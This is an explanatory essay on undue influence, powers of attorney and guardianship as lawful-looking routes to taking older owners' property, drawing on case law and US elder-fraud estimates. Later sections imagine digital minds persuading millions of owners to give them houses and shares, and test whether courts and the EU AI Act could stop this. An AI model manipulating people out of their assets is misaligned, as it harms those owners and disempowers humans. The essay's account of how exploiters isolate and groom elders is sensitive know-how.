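# Undue influence, manipulation and guardianship as routes to taking human assets

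## How can property be taken with the owner's consent or a court's approval?

Undue influence is persuasion that overrides a person's own judgment, and a court may undo a gift, sale or will that results from it. In a guardianship, a court appoints a person or body, the guardian, to make decisions for someone else, the ward. These are separate branches of law, but in both, owners can lose a house or their life savings without a break-in or a forged signature. Both also use the idea of a fiduciary, someone legally required to act in another's interest, such as a trustee, guardian or lawyer.

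*Undue Influence* (Quinn, Goldman and colleagues, 2010), a study for the San Francisco probate court, traces the doctrine of undue influence to England and describes a case that Francis Bacon heard as Lord Chancellor in 1617. A woman had gained influence over a weak old man by pretending affection and turning him against his relatives. He made a deed and a will in her favour, and her threats kept him from revoking them. When he died, she held everything he had owned. Bacon set aside both documents and gave the estate to the next of kin.

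### Four ways to lose a house

An eighty-year-old widow who owns her house outright and has savings in a bank can lose control of them in several ways. A thief can take them without her agreement, for example by forging her name on a deed. A fraudster can get her agreement by lying to her. She can also agree without being lied to, because she is fond of the person asking, depends on them, or is tired of refusing. And a court can put her property under someone else's control whether or not she agrees.

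Theft, fraud, agreed transfer and court-ordered control can overlap. A forged power of attorney can make a theft look like an agreed transfer. A guardian with court authority over a ward's account still has no authority to buy himself a car with the money. Distinguishing the four routes is still useful because they leave different documents and give different people the right to object.

Suppose the widow gives the house to a neighbour who has become her only regular visitor. She signs a deed, the neighbour files it in the public land records, and ownership passes to the neighbour. If she gives away savings, the only record may be a line on a bank statement. While she is alive, she is the obvious person to challenge the gift. *Trial Court Must Decide If Deed Obtained By Undue Influence* (2000) describes a North Carolina case in which Irene Stephenson did so. In 1996 she deeded her home and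 sixteen acres to a Baptist church, keeping the right to live there for life, and shortly afterwards she went to court to undo the deed. She claimed that church members had come to her nursing home with an attorney and the deed for her to sign.

A gift by will transfers no property until the giver dies, so the people who challenge it are those who expected to inherit, and they may not be relatives. Church Law & Tax's *Court Ruled Elderly Widow Was Not the Victim of “Undue Influence”* concerns a Minnesota widow who had planned to leave most of her estate to the Salvation Army and another church agency. In her mid-nineties she grew close to a physician. The two charities contested her later will and lost.

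A power of attorney is a document in which the widow authorises another person, her agent, to act for her. The document itself transfers no property, but it lets the agent sign whatever it allows, such as withdrawals, a mortgage or a sale. The agent is a fiduciary, but according to the Department of Justice's *Mistreatment and Abuse by Guardians and Other Fiduciaries*, agents have a great deal of authority and access to money "without regular oversight". The widow can revoke the document, and she can ask a court to make the agent account for the money or to cancel deeds that the agent had no right to sign.

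*Smith v. Wells Fargo Bank* (Thompson, 2010), a decision of the District of Columbia's highest court, shows how quickly an agent can use a power of attorney to transfer a house to herself. Willie Smith was ninety and dying of pancreatic cancer. A power of attorney dated 4 November 2005 named his daughter Mary as his agent. Eleven days later she used it to deed his house to herself for ten dollars, and he died the next day. A year later she borrowed $220,000 against the house and then defaulted. Six of her seven siblings sued her and the bank in June 2007, claiming that the power of attorney did not authorize her to make gifts to herself and that the signature was not their father's.

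The siblings' case also depended on who may sue after the owner dies. That right belongs to the personal representative of the estate, and a family that overlooks this rule can lose years. The siblings filed their case a week before one of the brothers was appointed to that role.

When the widow sells her house, she signs a contract and a deed and receives money, which is easier to spend or give away than the house. Courts will usually let the sale stand if the buyer did not lie or apply improper pressure, even if the buyer knew far more about the property than she did. A successful challenge therefore needs some fault beyond a low price. In a 1973 Pennsylvania case, Beulah Seaman deeded her farm to her brother Dewey after he falsely told her that he would pay and that Joan, whose financial advice she relied on, approved of the deal. The trial court found undue influence in the deed, and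 Chief Justice Jones upheld a finding of fraud.

A judge can order guardianship without the widow's signature. A relative or a public agency files a petition claiming that she cannot manage, and a judge who accepts the evidence appoints a guardian. The house and savings still belong to her, but the guardian decides what happens to them. Many US states call a guardian who controls property a conservator. Quinn and colleagues quote California's ground for appointing one, which is that the person is substantially unable to manage money or to "resist fraud or undue influence". So evidence that the neighbour is talking the widow out of her savings can be a court's reason for taking control of those savings away from her.

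Guardianship leaves the fullest record of the four because it produces a petition, an order and a court file. The ward, a relative or an agency can go back to the same court. According to the Department of Justice, that court can freeze accounts, order an audit, demand repayment, remove the guardian or end the guardianship. The department lists guardianship as one remedy for abuse of a power of attorney, but the same page describes guardians who abuse their wards.

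### Void and voidable transfers

Lawyers call a transfer void if it never had any legal effect, and voidable if it stands until a court sets it aside at the request of the person wronged or someone acting for them. This distinction determines whether the widow, or her estate, gets the house back.

*Faison v Lewis* (Rivera, 2015), a decision of New York's highest court, dealt with void deeds. Percy Gogins owned half of a three-family house in Brooklyn, and his niece owned the other half, which her mother had given her. In February 2001 the niece recorded a "corrected" deed that transferred his half to her, and he died the following month. His daughter, Dorothy Faison, sued in 2002, alleging forgery, but a court dismissed the case because she was not yet the administrator of his estate. In 2009 the niece borrowed $269,332 from Bank of America against the house. In 2010 Faison, now the administrator,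 sued again. The bank argued that the six-year limit for fraud claims had run out.

The bank lost. The appeal required the judges to assume that the deed was forged. Rivera reasoned that, on that assumption, the niece never owned Gogins's half and could not mortgage it, so the bank had no valid claim on that half, and the passage of time could not make the deed valid. Chief Judge Lippman dissented and would have applied the six-year limit.

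A deed the owner really signed is treated differently, even if the owner was deceived into signing it. Under New York law, as restated in Rivera, such a deed passes title to the wrongdoer until a court sets it aside. Until then, the wrongdoer can sell or mortgage the property to a bona fide purchaser, meaning a buyer or lender who gives value and has no notice of the owner's claim. The law protects that buyer's or lender's interest in the property. California applies the same rule to undue influence. *Unwinding An Abusive Or Fraudulent Real Estate Transaction?* (2009) quotes an appeal decision, *Fallon v. Triangle Management Services*, under which the giver may rescind a deed obtained by undue influence but a bona fide purchaser can enforce it.

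The Californian rule assumes that the owner knows she is signing a deed. If the neighbour slips a deed among hospital forms and she signs it unknowingly, some courts make an exception and treat the deed like a forgery.

The Smith family's case applied both rules to one house. Thompson held that the bank was a bona fide purchaser because the power of attorney allowed gifts made to reduce taxes, parents often give property to adult children for that purpose, and a lender could not have learned from the land records that Mary Smith had siblings. This protected the bank on every ground except forgery. Thompson also noted that courts elsewhere had protected lenders against claims that an owner's mind was failing or that someone had unduly influenced him. But if the signature was forged, the bank had no rights in the house, so the court sent that single issue back for trial.

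Anyone who wants to keep what they take is much better off with a genuine signature than a forged one. If the neighbour forges the widow's name, her estate may be able to recover the house decades later from whoever holds it. But if the neighbour talks her into signing and then mortgages the house, the lender's claim survives, and she must pursue the neighbour for money that may be gone. Undoing a voidable transfer also depends on somebody bringing a case in time. An owner who is still under the persuader's influence will not bring one, and her relatives may have no right to do so while she is alive and of sound mind.

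### Fraud without pressure, pressure without fraud

In *Sanger v. McDonald* (1908), the Arkansas Supreme Court distinguished undue influence from fraud. Undue influence substitutes another person's will for the giver's. Fraud makes something false appear true to the giver, leading her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. A defrauded giver still reasons for herself, whereas undue influence can occur even when the giver's information is accurate.

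That case concerned Mary Johnson, a widow of 66 who faced a dangerous cancer operation. She left two married daughters a strip each of a city block in Little Rock, a son ten dollars, and nearly everything else to the four children who lived with her. One of those four, Will, had carried messages between his mother and his sisters about what they expected, and had handed the lawyer the notes for the will. Both sides agreed that she was of sound mind. A jury found for the married daughters, but the state's supreme court reversed the verdict because the evidence established neither fraud nor undue influence. Influence that springs from natural affection is legitimate, the judges said, and living with one's mother and helping with her business does not overturn her will. (Where the law draws the line is a matter of several tests, and they vary between states.)

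The two wrongs often occur together. In *Bounds v. Bounds*, a 1964 Texas case, a mother had deeded about 354 acres to her son. The jury found that she understood the deed when she signed it, but also that her son had a fiduciary relationship to her, took unfair advantage of it, and told her falsely that her other children had abandoned her. The court cancelled the deed for undue influence. The lie mattered because it made her resent her other children.

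Undue influence does not require a false statement, though. The definition Jones gave includes relentless asking and "superiority of will or mind", and a person can exert either while saying only true things. This makes undue influence harder to prove. A court can check a statement against the facts, but to find that one person's will displaced another's, it has to reconstruct their relationship, usually from circumstantial evidence about conversations that nobody else heard. A court can also find undue influence when the owner was of sound mind. Quinn and colleagues cite a Californian decision, *Estate of Olson*, for the view that persuaders have overcome strong minds too, though this may take more ingenuity and be harder to prove.

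### If people live from what they own

Suppose digital minds (AI systems or emulated brains that can pursue their own aims in an economy) come to do most of the work. Wages shrink, and people live mainly off their land, shares and savings. Property rules formally remain in place, and the digital minds follow them. Wealth could still pass out of human hands, because owners agree to give it away or sell it, or because courts find them unable to manage it and appoint someone more capable to do so.

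Taking property with the owner's consent or a court's approval is a different danger from outright seizure, because all the legal paperwork is in order. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a future of outright seizure, in which the law has failed and capable AI disregards human property rights and captures all physical capital.

Several researchers support the economic premise. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues report that labour has received about 60 percent of US output for over a century. They expect that share to fall towards zero if AI replaces human work, and they also fear manipulation strong enough to override human judgment. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that once machines remove the need for human labour, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, whose share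 in rich countries has historically been 20 to 40 percent. Forethought's follow-up, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, is more cautious. It suggests that some wages would survive if people keep paying for things that are valuable partly because a human makes them, such as a live concert.

Two further conditions are open to doubt. First, the digital minds must be able to own things, or have people and companies own things for them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, which they present as a change to existing law. Second, the digital minds must have a reason to respect property. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi argues that they would, even if humans became "pure rentiers", but Filan doubts that the argument protects owners who produce nothing.

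Wealth is also very unevenly spread. Trammell reports that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, and real estate makes up about half of what the poorer half of the population owns. He expects automation to add little to the value of ordinary houses but a lot to the value of shares in firms. It seems to follow that most of the wealth worth persuading anyone out of would belong to a fairly small number of large shareholders, who can afford good lawyers, rather than to ordinary homeowners.

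The worry would be stronger if persuaders regularly obtained large assets from people of sound mind, courts seldom reversed the transfers, and guardians stripped estates while judges approved their accounts. It would be stronger still if AI systems were better than skilled humans at getting people to hand over real money. It would be weaker if losses fell mainly on people with failing memories, since most owners would then be fairly safe, or if inexpensive protections, such as a bank's delay on a large withdrawal or a trust that the owner cannot empty, stopped most attempts.

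Human cases bear on these questions because a digital mind would be persuading the same kind of people and, if the law stayed as it is, would face the same deeds, courts and time limits. But they are weak evidence, partly because court reports contain only the disputes that somebody noticed and could afford to bring, and no record shows the cases where the persuader succeeded and the victim died content. The Department of Justice also acknowledges that information on the number of guardianship cases involving abuse is limited.

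A digital mind differs from the widow's neighbour in other ways too. The neighbour can work on only a few people at a time, gets tired, and may go to prison. A digital mind might talk to millions of owners at once, and its advantage in ability over everyone could be as large as a sharp nephew's over a confused aunt. But owners might have digital advisers of their own. And as Filan points out, people can log an AI's training data and inspect its neurons far more easily than a human's. A judge might therefore one day have better evidence about how a digital persuader works than any court has had about the neighbour.

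## When does the law treat persuasion as undue influence?

A persuader's conversations with an owner rarely have witnesses, so English and American courts have based most of the law of undue influence on facts that are easier to prove: whom the owner trusted, what she gave away and whom else she spoke to before signing.

### How the burden of proof shifts

English judges worked out the main rule in *Allcard v Skinner*, an 1887 appeal about gifts to a religious order. Miss Allcard was 26 when a clergyman introduced her to an Anglican sisterhood that worked among the London poor (Allen, 2022). She took vows of poverty and obedience, and a rule of the order forbade her to consult outsiders without the lady superior's permission. Over several years she gave nearly £8,500 in cheques and railway stock, and most of the money went towards building a hospital. She left in 1879, sued in 1885 and lost.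 She then appealed, but only for the railway stock that the lady superior still held.

Lord Justice Lindley, whose judgment is reprinted in legalguide.ie's *Undue Influence Remedies*, found that nobody had deceived Miss Allcard or put pressure on her beyond that of the vows themselves, and that the lady superior had kept nothing for her own use. He also said that courts do not rescue people from their own folly, only from being "victimised by other people". Yet all three appeal judges thought that Miss Allcard could have undone the gifts when she left in 1879, because she had promised absolute obedience to the person receiving them and could not freely ask anyone else for advice. Lindley held that if a gift to someone in a position of confidence is too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other "ordinary motives on which ordinary men act", the recipient has to justify it.

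Lord Justice Cotton explained why a court can intervene even when the recipient is innocent. If someone bullied or tricked the giver, the court acts because of that wrong, but if the influence comes from the relationship itself, it acts as a matter of public policy, to stop people abusing such relationships. In the second case, it needs no proof that this recipient did so.

Lord Nicholls restated the rule in the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which combined eight disputes over homes that wives had mortgaged to cover their husbands' debts. Under his version, the widow must still prove her claim against her neighbour, but she needs no evidence of threats or nagging. She can show that she relied on him to handle her money, or that he had come to dominate her. She must also show that the gift "calls for explanation", meaning that their relationship does not readily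 account for it. The court can then infer that he abused her trust, and he has to produce evidence against that inference. He needs a stronger explanation the worse the transaction was for her.

If the neighbour were her solicitor, doctor, trustee or guardian, she would not have to prove that she trusted him, because the court would assume that he had influence over her and would not let him deny it. She would still have to show that the gift needed explaining. Otherwise, Lord Nicholls pointed out, every Christmas present from a child to a parent would be suspect. Marriage is not one of these relationships, and a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily need explaining either, since the couple usually live off the same income.

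California's version, for wills, has an extra element. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Rice v. Clark* (2002), the burden of proof shifts if the influencer had a confidential relationship with the person making the will, took an active part in getting it prepared or signed, and would benefit unduly from it. The facts of that case show how much can depend on the word "unduly". Cecilia Clare was a childless widow whose real estate was worth more than $4.5 million when she died. Richard Clark began as her handyman. By the end of 1994 he was helping with her bills and going with her to the bank, and she was giving him roughly $250 to $350 a day in cash. In June 1995 she walked out of a lawyer's office rather than sign a trust that left everything to Clark and his wife. Over breakfast in a park, Clark told her that any other lawyer would draw up the same papers and charge her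 again, and she went back and signed.

A college that had stood to inherit most of Clare's estate under her earlier will sued for undue influence and lost. The trial court found that Clark had not benefited unduly, because Clare had no close family or other friends and he was therefore a natural person to inherit from her. Owen Rice, a tenant who was next in line under the trust, then relied on a different law, which California had passed after reports that an Orange County attorney was writing himself into his elderly clients' wills. It disqualified anyone who drafted a document in their own favour, and any fiduciary who transcribed such a document or had someone else do it. Rice also lost, because the state's supreme court held that Clark had not done enough to be disqualified by making the appointments and supplying the lists of assets.

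### Independent advice and delay

Once the burden has shifted, the recipient's best answer is usually that the giver took independent advice first. In a 2002 English appeal, *Hammond v Osborn and Another*, the court called such advice "usually the crucial evidence". But a solicitor's presence does not guarantee success. In *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, the judges required the advice to be "relevant and effective to free the donor" from the influence. In Estates Gazette's report of the same case, *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, the recipient stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing, but she still lost.

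Estates Gazette cites a 1911 judgment, *In re Coomber*, for the point that a lawyer can give independent advice without approving of the gift. So if the widow gives away her house after her solicitor tells her that doing so is foolish, the gift may still stand. Allen finds that judges disagree about this. Some accept advice that the giver heard and ignored, while others make it nearly impossible for the recipient to win unless the giver followed it. The Australian *Hartigan* case shows how strict a court can be. A Hare Krishna follower gave her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a community, even though they had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching on giving. The judge found no exploitation but still set the gift aside.

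Lenders face a less demanding standard. Under *Etridge*, a bank that knows a wife is guaranteeing her husband's debts can ordinarily rely on a solicitor's confirmation that he has advised her. The wives' lawyers called this system a charade. Lord Nicholls replied that requiring solicitors to certify that the husband had not applied pressure would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive. Lord Bingham said the procedure should virtually remove the risk that a husband has misled his wife about the facts, but only reduce the risk that he has overborne her.

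A giver with a good claim can still lose it by waiting. The court refused to return Miss Allcard's stock because she had sued six years after leaving the sisterhood. But courts don't necessarily count the delay from the day of the gift. In Law Journals' report of *Evans & ors v Lloyd & anr* (2013), relatives challenged a worker's gift of all his substantial property to the defendants. They lost, but the judge reasoned that if there had been undue influence, it would have lasted until the man died, so his death was the earliest date from which to count delay. This helps heirs whose relative never got free of the persuader, but it doesn't help them recover money already spent, since Lindley would have returned only what the sisterhood had not yet spent with Miss Allcard's approval.

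### California's four factors

Psychiatrists who give evidence in these cases have complained that they lacked a clear definition. *Assessing Undue Influence* (2016) credits California with a better one, which applies to wills, trusts, conservatorships and financial abuse of older people. It took effect in 2014 as section 15610.70 of the state's Welfare and Institutions Code. The section, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* (2025), defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that makes someone act, or not act, by overcoming their free will, and that "results in inequity". A court must consider four factors: the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the influencer's actions or tactics, and the equity of the result. An unfair result alone is not sufficient proof of undue influence.

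Suppose the widow is eighty, lost her husband in January and broke her hip in March. The neighbour, a retired bookkeeper, pays her bills, cooks for her and answers her phone. Her will leaves the house to a niece, but when the niece calls, he says her aunt is too tired to talk. In June he suggests that the house would be safer in his name. He drives the widow to a notary on a Sunday evening and asks her not to tell anyone. The house is worth $600,000, and hiring someone for the help he has given so far would have cost her about $10,000.

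Her vulnerability is easy to show. The statute lists age, injury, emotional distress, isolation and dependency, and the neighbour knew about all of them. She need not have dementia, since impaired thinking is only one item on the list. His apparent authority comes from caring for her and from his bookkeeping. His tactics include keeping the niece away, proposing the change of ownership himself, choosing an odd hour and asking for secrecy. The result is that she has given up $600,000 to someone she has depended on for a few months, in return for $10,000 of help and against the plan in her will. A court would very probably find undue influence.

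Suppose instead that the niece visits every week, the widow raises the idea herself, and her own lawyer draws up the deed at a morning appointment. The widow is as frail and the result as lopsided as before, but hardly any tactics remain. A judge would still have her frailty and his role as carer to consider besides the result. The statute assigns no weights to the four factors, so two reasonable judges could decide this version differently.

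### A checklist that nobody has validated

Adult protective services agencies investigate abuse of older and disabled adults. Their social workers see more undue influence than anyone else, according to *Definition of Undue Influence* (2016), a presentation hosted by the agencies' national association, NAPSA. The lack of a definition had prompted the San Francisco court's 2010 study by Quinn and colleagues, which called for a screening tool. The new statute gave the tool's designers specific behaviours to list.

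Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) developed the California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST). They held four focus groups with 33 protective services staff, had 15 staff test a draft, and interviewed four elder abuse experts and two administrators. The tool is a checklist with a section for each of the four factors. Under vulnerability, a social worker can tick boxes for poor health, memory problems, grief or isolation, among others, or tick "no apparent vulnerability".

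That process makes it likely that the boxes match what experienced staff look for, but it doesn't show that the ticks pick out the right cases. *Susceptibility to Undue Influence*, a review of the medical expert's role in disputes over estates, reports that no study has assessed the validity or reliability of CUIST or any other formal tool for undue influence. So nobody knows how often two social workers would fill it in the same way, or how often its result would agree with a court's. *Undue Influence and Exploitation*, a practitioner's page that lists fourteen criteria, cautions that no particular number of ticks makes undue influence certain. Psychiatric Times describes a different questionnaire whose items grouped statistically into a single factor, "control". This is some evidence that the items measure one thing, but it does not establish that a high scorer gave property away against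 their own judgment.

### A persuader who tells only the truth

Now replace the neighbour with a digital mind that has advised the widow for years. It never lies, sets no deadline and hides nothing from the niece, and its advice on money and health is better than any she could buy from a person. It suggests that she give her house to a company that holds property on its behalf. She thinks about it for six months and signs. (How far real AI systems out-persuade people is a question for experiments. Assume here that the gap is large.)

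The tactics factor loses most of its force. California's list of tactics includes affection, claims of expertise and proposing the change in property rights, but not lying. A warm, expert adviser that raised the idea itself would fit all three, but so would a good financial planner. English law is more specific. Lord Nicholls held that a husband whose wife leaves the major financial decisions to him owes her candour and fairness. A persuader in that position would risk a finding of undue influence if it mentioned only the true facts that favoured the gift, but not, at least on this ground, if it also volunteered the facts against it.

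The widow still qualifies as vulnerable, but a healthy shareholder of 45 does not seem to. The shareholder's lawyer could argue that anybody is vulnerable next to a far abler persuader, and the statute's list is open-ended enough to allow it. But vulnerability would then apply to everyone, so it would no longer distinguish one case from another.

Apparent authority, by contrast, counts for more than it did with the neighbour. The statute names experts, and years of reliance on a single adviser are what Lord Nicholls meant by trust and confidence. The result also still counts, because the widow has given away a house. But the persuader could point out that its advice had earned her more than the house was worth. If the persuader had gradually changed what she wanted, the gift might not depart from her earlier intentions. And if the company paid the market price, there would be little inequity.

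For large gifts, then, truthfulness is a weak defence. The English presumption can arise without misconduct, as it did against Miss Allcard's lady superior and the Hare Krishna founders. The digital mind would have to rely on independent advice, and under the *Pesticcio* test that advice must actually have freed the giver from its influence. Perhaps no human advice could do that if the persuader can answer every doubt a solicitor raises. Judges who applied the test literally would then have to undo every large gift to such a persuader that the giver or her heirs challenged in time, which would be close to a ban on such gifts. If they instead accepted a solicitor's certificate, as *Etridge* lets banks do, they would undo hardly any. The existing cases suggest that courts would be strict about gifts and lenient about commercial deals, but no court has faced a persuader like this one.

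### Is "free will" a workable standard?

Persuasion can be "excessive" only relative to a normal amount, which neither the statute nor the cases define. Lord Nicholls would undo a transaction when the consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will", and he said the test could not be more precise. Miss Allcard's case shows how far judges can differ on the same facts. The Spectator, reporting the trial in February 1887, described evidence that she was unusually intelligent, had taken good (though not legal) advice and knew exactly what she had done. The trial judge concluded that she had been a free agent, but three appeal judges disagreed.

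Courts have no baseline for judging influence, so they ask what is usual. Lindley asked whether ordinary motives could explain the gift. Lord Nicholls compared a husband's conduct with that expected of a reasonable husband, who may exaggerate his business prospects a little. Both approaches rely on long experience of how families and friends behave. Nobody yet has such experience of digital advisers, so a judge would have little to compare one with.

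Critics doubt that the standard works well even for people. In *First thoughts on RBS v Etridge*, Mitchell (2001) read Lord Nicholls as requiring a transaction that the claimant would not have entered without undue influence. On that reading the test is circular, because the claimant must prove her whole case before the other side has to answer it. Lindley's wording avoids this circularity, since a judge can ask whether ordinary motives explain a gift without first deciding how the recipient got it.

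Allen objects that the doctrine reflects prejudice. Victorian England distrusted religious sisterhoods, and a test of "ordinary motives" counts against anyone whose religion asks for extraordinary gifts. He reports that claimants won all three English religious cases that judges decided on the merits since 1900, and all six in Australian supreme courts since 2000. Those results could reflect bias, or only the strongest claims may have reached judgment. Outcomes may also depend partly on a judge's view of who ought to inherit. Clark kept Clare's estate partly because Clare had no close relatives. If she had had a devoted niece, the same breakfast in the park might have looked like undue influence.

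Defenders of the doctrine reply that it must be flexible. Lindley noted that no court had ever tried to define undue influence, which he thought could take as many forms as fraud. A century later Lord Scarman, in *National Westminster Bank v Morgan*, wrote that "definition is a poor instrument" for deciding what is unconscionable. *Rice v. Clark* gives them some support, because the precise statute in that case did not cover a man who had arranged nearly everything but had done none of the typing. A capable persuader would read a precise rule and stay just outside it. But under a flexible doctrine, owners and recipients often cannot know whether a gift is valid until a judge has ruled. Flexibility seems worth that uncertainty for gifts of a house or most of someone's savings, but it would be hard to justify for everyday transactions.

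### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

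Unlike the older law, this lets a regulator act before anyone has lost a house, without waiting for a victim who may still be under the persuader's influence to come forward. The clause on vulnerability doesn't require deception. Under both clauses, the effect on behaviour is enough, even if the company did not intend it.

Article 5, though, has much the same gap as the tactics factor when the persuader is a wholly candid system. Such a system deceives nobody, and an owner who has heard every relevant fact, including those against the gift, can hardly claim that she was unable to make an informed decision. Her best argument would be that the system exploited her age or situation, which a healthy, wealthy shareholder could not easily argue. Article 5 also contains no presumption like the one in *Etridge* and no procedure for returning property. A regulator might fine the company that supplied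 the system, but the widow would still have to sue under her own country's law to get her house back.

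## How are older people talked out of their money, and how much is lost?

Very few of these losses lead to a lawsuit, so the evidence of their scale comes from complaints, surveys and estimates. American agencies study them as elder financial exploitation, which AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, defines as "the illegal or improper use of an older adult's funds, property, or assets". The term covers a grandson who steals a bank card as well as a neighbour who talks a widow into a gift. Before AARP made its own estimate in 2023, others had put the yearly cost in the United States at $2.9 billion, $36.5 billion and $273.5 billion.

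### Why the official totals differ

People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That was 59 percent more than in 2024, while the number of complaints rose by 37 percent, to 201,266. The average loss was $38,500, and 12,444 people lost more than $100,000 each. Older people lost $3.5 billion to fake investments, nearly twice as much as the year before. They lost about $1 billion to criminals posing as technical support and $584 million to those who feigned romance or friendship. Not all of the $7.7 billion involved persuasion, since the total includes crimes such as identity theft.

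Older people reported losing $352 million in complaints that mentioned AI. The FBI believes that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved, but its only argument is that AI-linked investment losses are much smaller than investment losses overall. That gap would also exist if most scammers were not using AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has much lower totals. People aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, up from about $600 million in 2020, according to its *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025* gives the total in the FTC's next report, published on 19 October 2026, as about $3 billion.

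The FTC's $2.4 billion is the lower of the two totals, even though the agency collects reports of every kind of fraud, online or not. Its figures for older people leave out FBI complaints, because the two agencies group ages differently. They also include only reports that gave the victim's age, about 45 percent of the fraud reports the FTC received in 2024. Adding the two agencies' totals together would count some losses twice, since some victims complain to both.

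Very large losses account for most of the growth in reported losses. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of older people who told the FTC they had lost less than $10,000 rose by 39 percent, while the number who had lost more than $100,000 rose from 1,136 to 5,125. In 2025 the latter number reached 6,769, which was 6 percent of older people's loss reports but 70 percent of the money they reported losing. Some of the rise may come from better reporting, as two economists found that making the FTC's website easier to use brought in many more complaints, especially from older people. But an easier form probably doesn't explain why reports of six-figure losses rose so much more than the rest.

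### From $2.4 billion to $81.5 billion

Most victims tell nobody except family and friends, so the FTC also estimates unreported losses. It relies on a 2020 study by the economist Devesh Raval, who took lists of affected customers from nine FTC cases and checked how many had complained. The share was 2 percent in cases where the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7 percent in cases where it was higher.

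The FTC estimates total fraud losses by dividing reported losses by estimated reporting rates. For 2024, people of all ages reported $154 million in losses of under $1,000 each, and dividing by 0.02 gives $7.7 billion. They reported $12.6 billion in larger losses, and dividing by 0.067 gives about $188 billion. The total is $195.9 billion. People aged 60 and over account for 42 percent of the money lost in reports that include an age. The FTC assumes that victims who left their age blank were about as old as others who lost similar amounts, and estimates that older people lost $81.5 billion.

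Nearly all of that figure comes from applying the 6.7 percent rate to the biggest losses, so that every $100,000 reported counts as about $1.5 million lost. But the average loss was below $10,000 in all nine of Raval's cases, and people who lose their life savings may be far more likely to complain than people who lose $2,000. The FTC therefore also calculates a low estimate, which assumes that everybody who lost $10,000 or more reported it. By that estimate, older people lost $10.1 billion in 2024. For 2025, the low and high estimates are $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion.

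The low estimate is almost certainly too low, because some people don't know they have anything to report. Between July 2025 and June 2026 the FBI contacted 10,143 victims of investment fraud, and 77 percent of them had not realised the investment was a scam, according to the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud*. The high estimate could be wrong in either direction, and nobody has measured reporting rates for six-figure losses well enough to tell. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended that agencies produce a single government-wide estimate of scam losses, but the FBI disagreed.

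### Do strangers or relatives take more?

These figures are unlikely to include a widow whose neighbour took her savings, because the FBI centre deals with internet crime and the FTC mostly hears about businesses and impostors. To include such cases, AARP (2023) and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, combined three data sets, removed likely duplicates and corrected for unreported cases. They estimated that Americans over 60 lose $28.3 billion a year, $20.3 billion (72 percent) of it to people they know and $8 billion to strangers.

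The correction for unreported cases changes that split a lot. AARP's researchers assumed that 87.5 percent of people exploited by someone they know never tell the authorities, and that a third of those exploited by strangers don't. Working backwards from those rates gives reported losses of roughly $2.5 billion to people the victim knew and $5.3 billion to strangers, so strangers took about two thirds of the total before the correction.

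Raval's study suggests that far fewer victims of strangers complain than AARP assumed. If only 6.7 percent did, the same $5.3 billion would imply that strangers take about $80 billion a year, and the share taken by relatives, friends and carers would fall to about a fifth. AARP itself has also cited a quite different reporting rate. Its report on exploitation during the pandemic repeated an earlier finding that only one in 44 older victims reports it (AARP, 2022). People close to the victim plausibly take many billions of dollars a year, but it is much less certain that they take most of the money.

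Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking people directly. Ron Acierno and colleagues (2010) interviewed 5,777 Americans aged 60 and over by telephone for the National Elder Mistreatment Study, and 5.2 percent described current financial abuse by a family member. David Burnes and colleagues (2017) pooled twelve studies of fraud and scams and estimated that about 5.4 percent of older Americans are victims each year. On these figures, family exploitation and fraud affect similar numbers of people. Both figures are probably underestimates, since surveys tend to miss people with dementia, and exploited parents may not report the abuse if the exploiter is in the room.

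In a 2023 survey of 1,169 adults for AARP, 21 percent knew a person aged 50 or over who had been exploited by someone the victim knew. This figure doesn't measure the share of older people who are exploited, because several respondents can know of the same victim.

Victims of relatives and carers often have practical reasons to keep quiet. AARP points out that they may not want to shame the family. They may also depend on the person taking the money. For example, a woman whose daughter bathes and feeds her could end up in a nursing home if she reports her daughter.

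### How a trusted person gains control

Exploitation by a trusted person can take months or years, and it usually starts with something the older person needs. Suppose a widow has stopped driving. Her neighbour takes her shopping, then collects her prescriptions, then opens her post and pays her bills, and by the end of the year she can hardly manage without him.

He also becomes the only person whose opinion she hears. He may be able to do this without turning anyone away, by sitting in on every visit and remarking afterwards that her niece seems very interested in the house. Then he asks for $200 to repair the car he drives her in. The amount hardly matters to either of them, but he learns whether she will agree and whether anybody notices. Next he asks for $5,000 and gives her a deadline and a reason for secrecy. He says a roofer needs a deposit by Friday and the niece would only make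 a fuss.

Finally he offers to save her trouble by adding his name to her account or getting a power of attorney. He then no longer has to persuade her each time he wants money. AARP reports that exploiters who know the victim are more likely to gain direct access to bank accounts, while strangers often rely on quick payments that are hard to reverse, such as wire transfers and gift cards.

The psychiatrist Bennett Blum summarises the pattern as isolation, dependency, emotional manipulation, acquiescence and loss. Such lists are more useful for reconstructing a case afterwards than for spotting one early, because a kind neighbour would also drive a widow to the shops and help with her bills.

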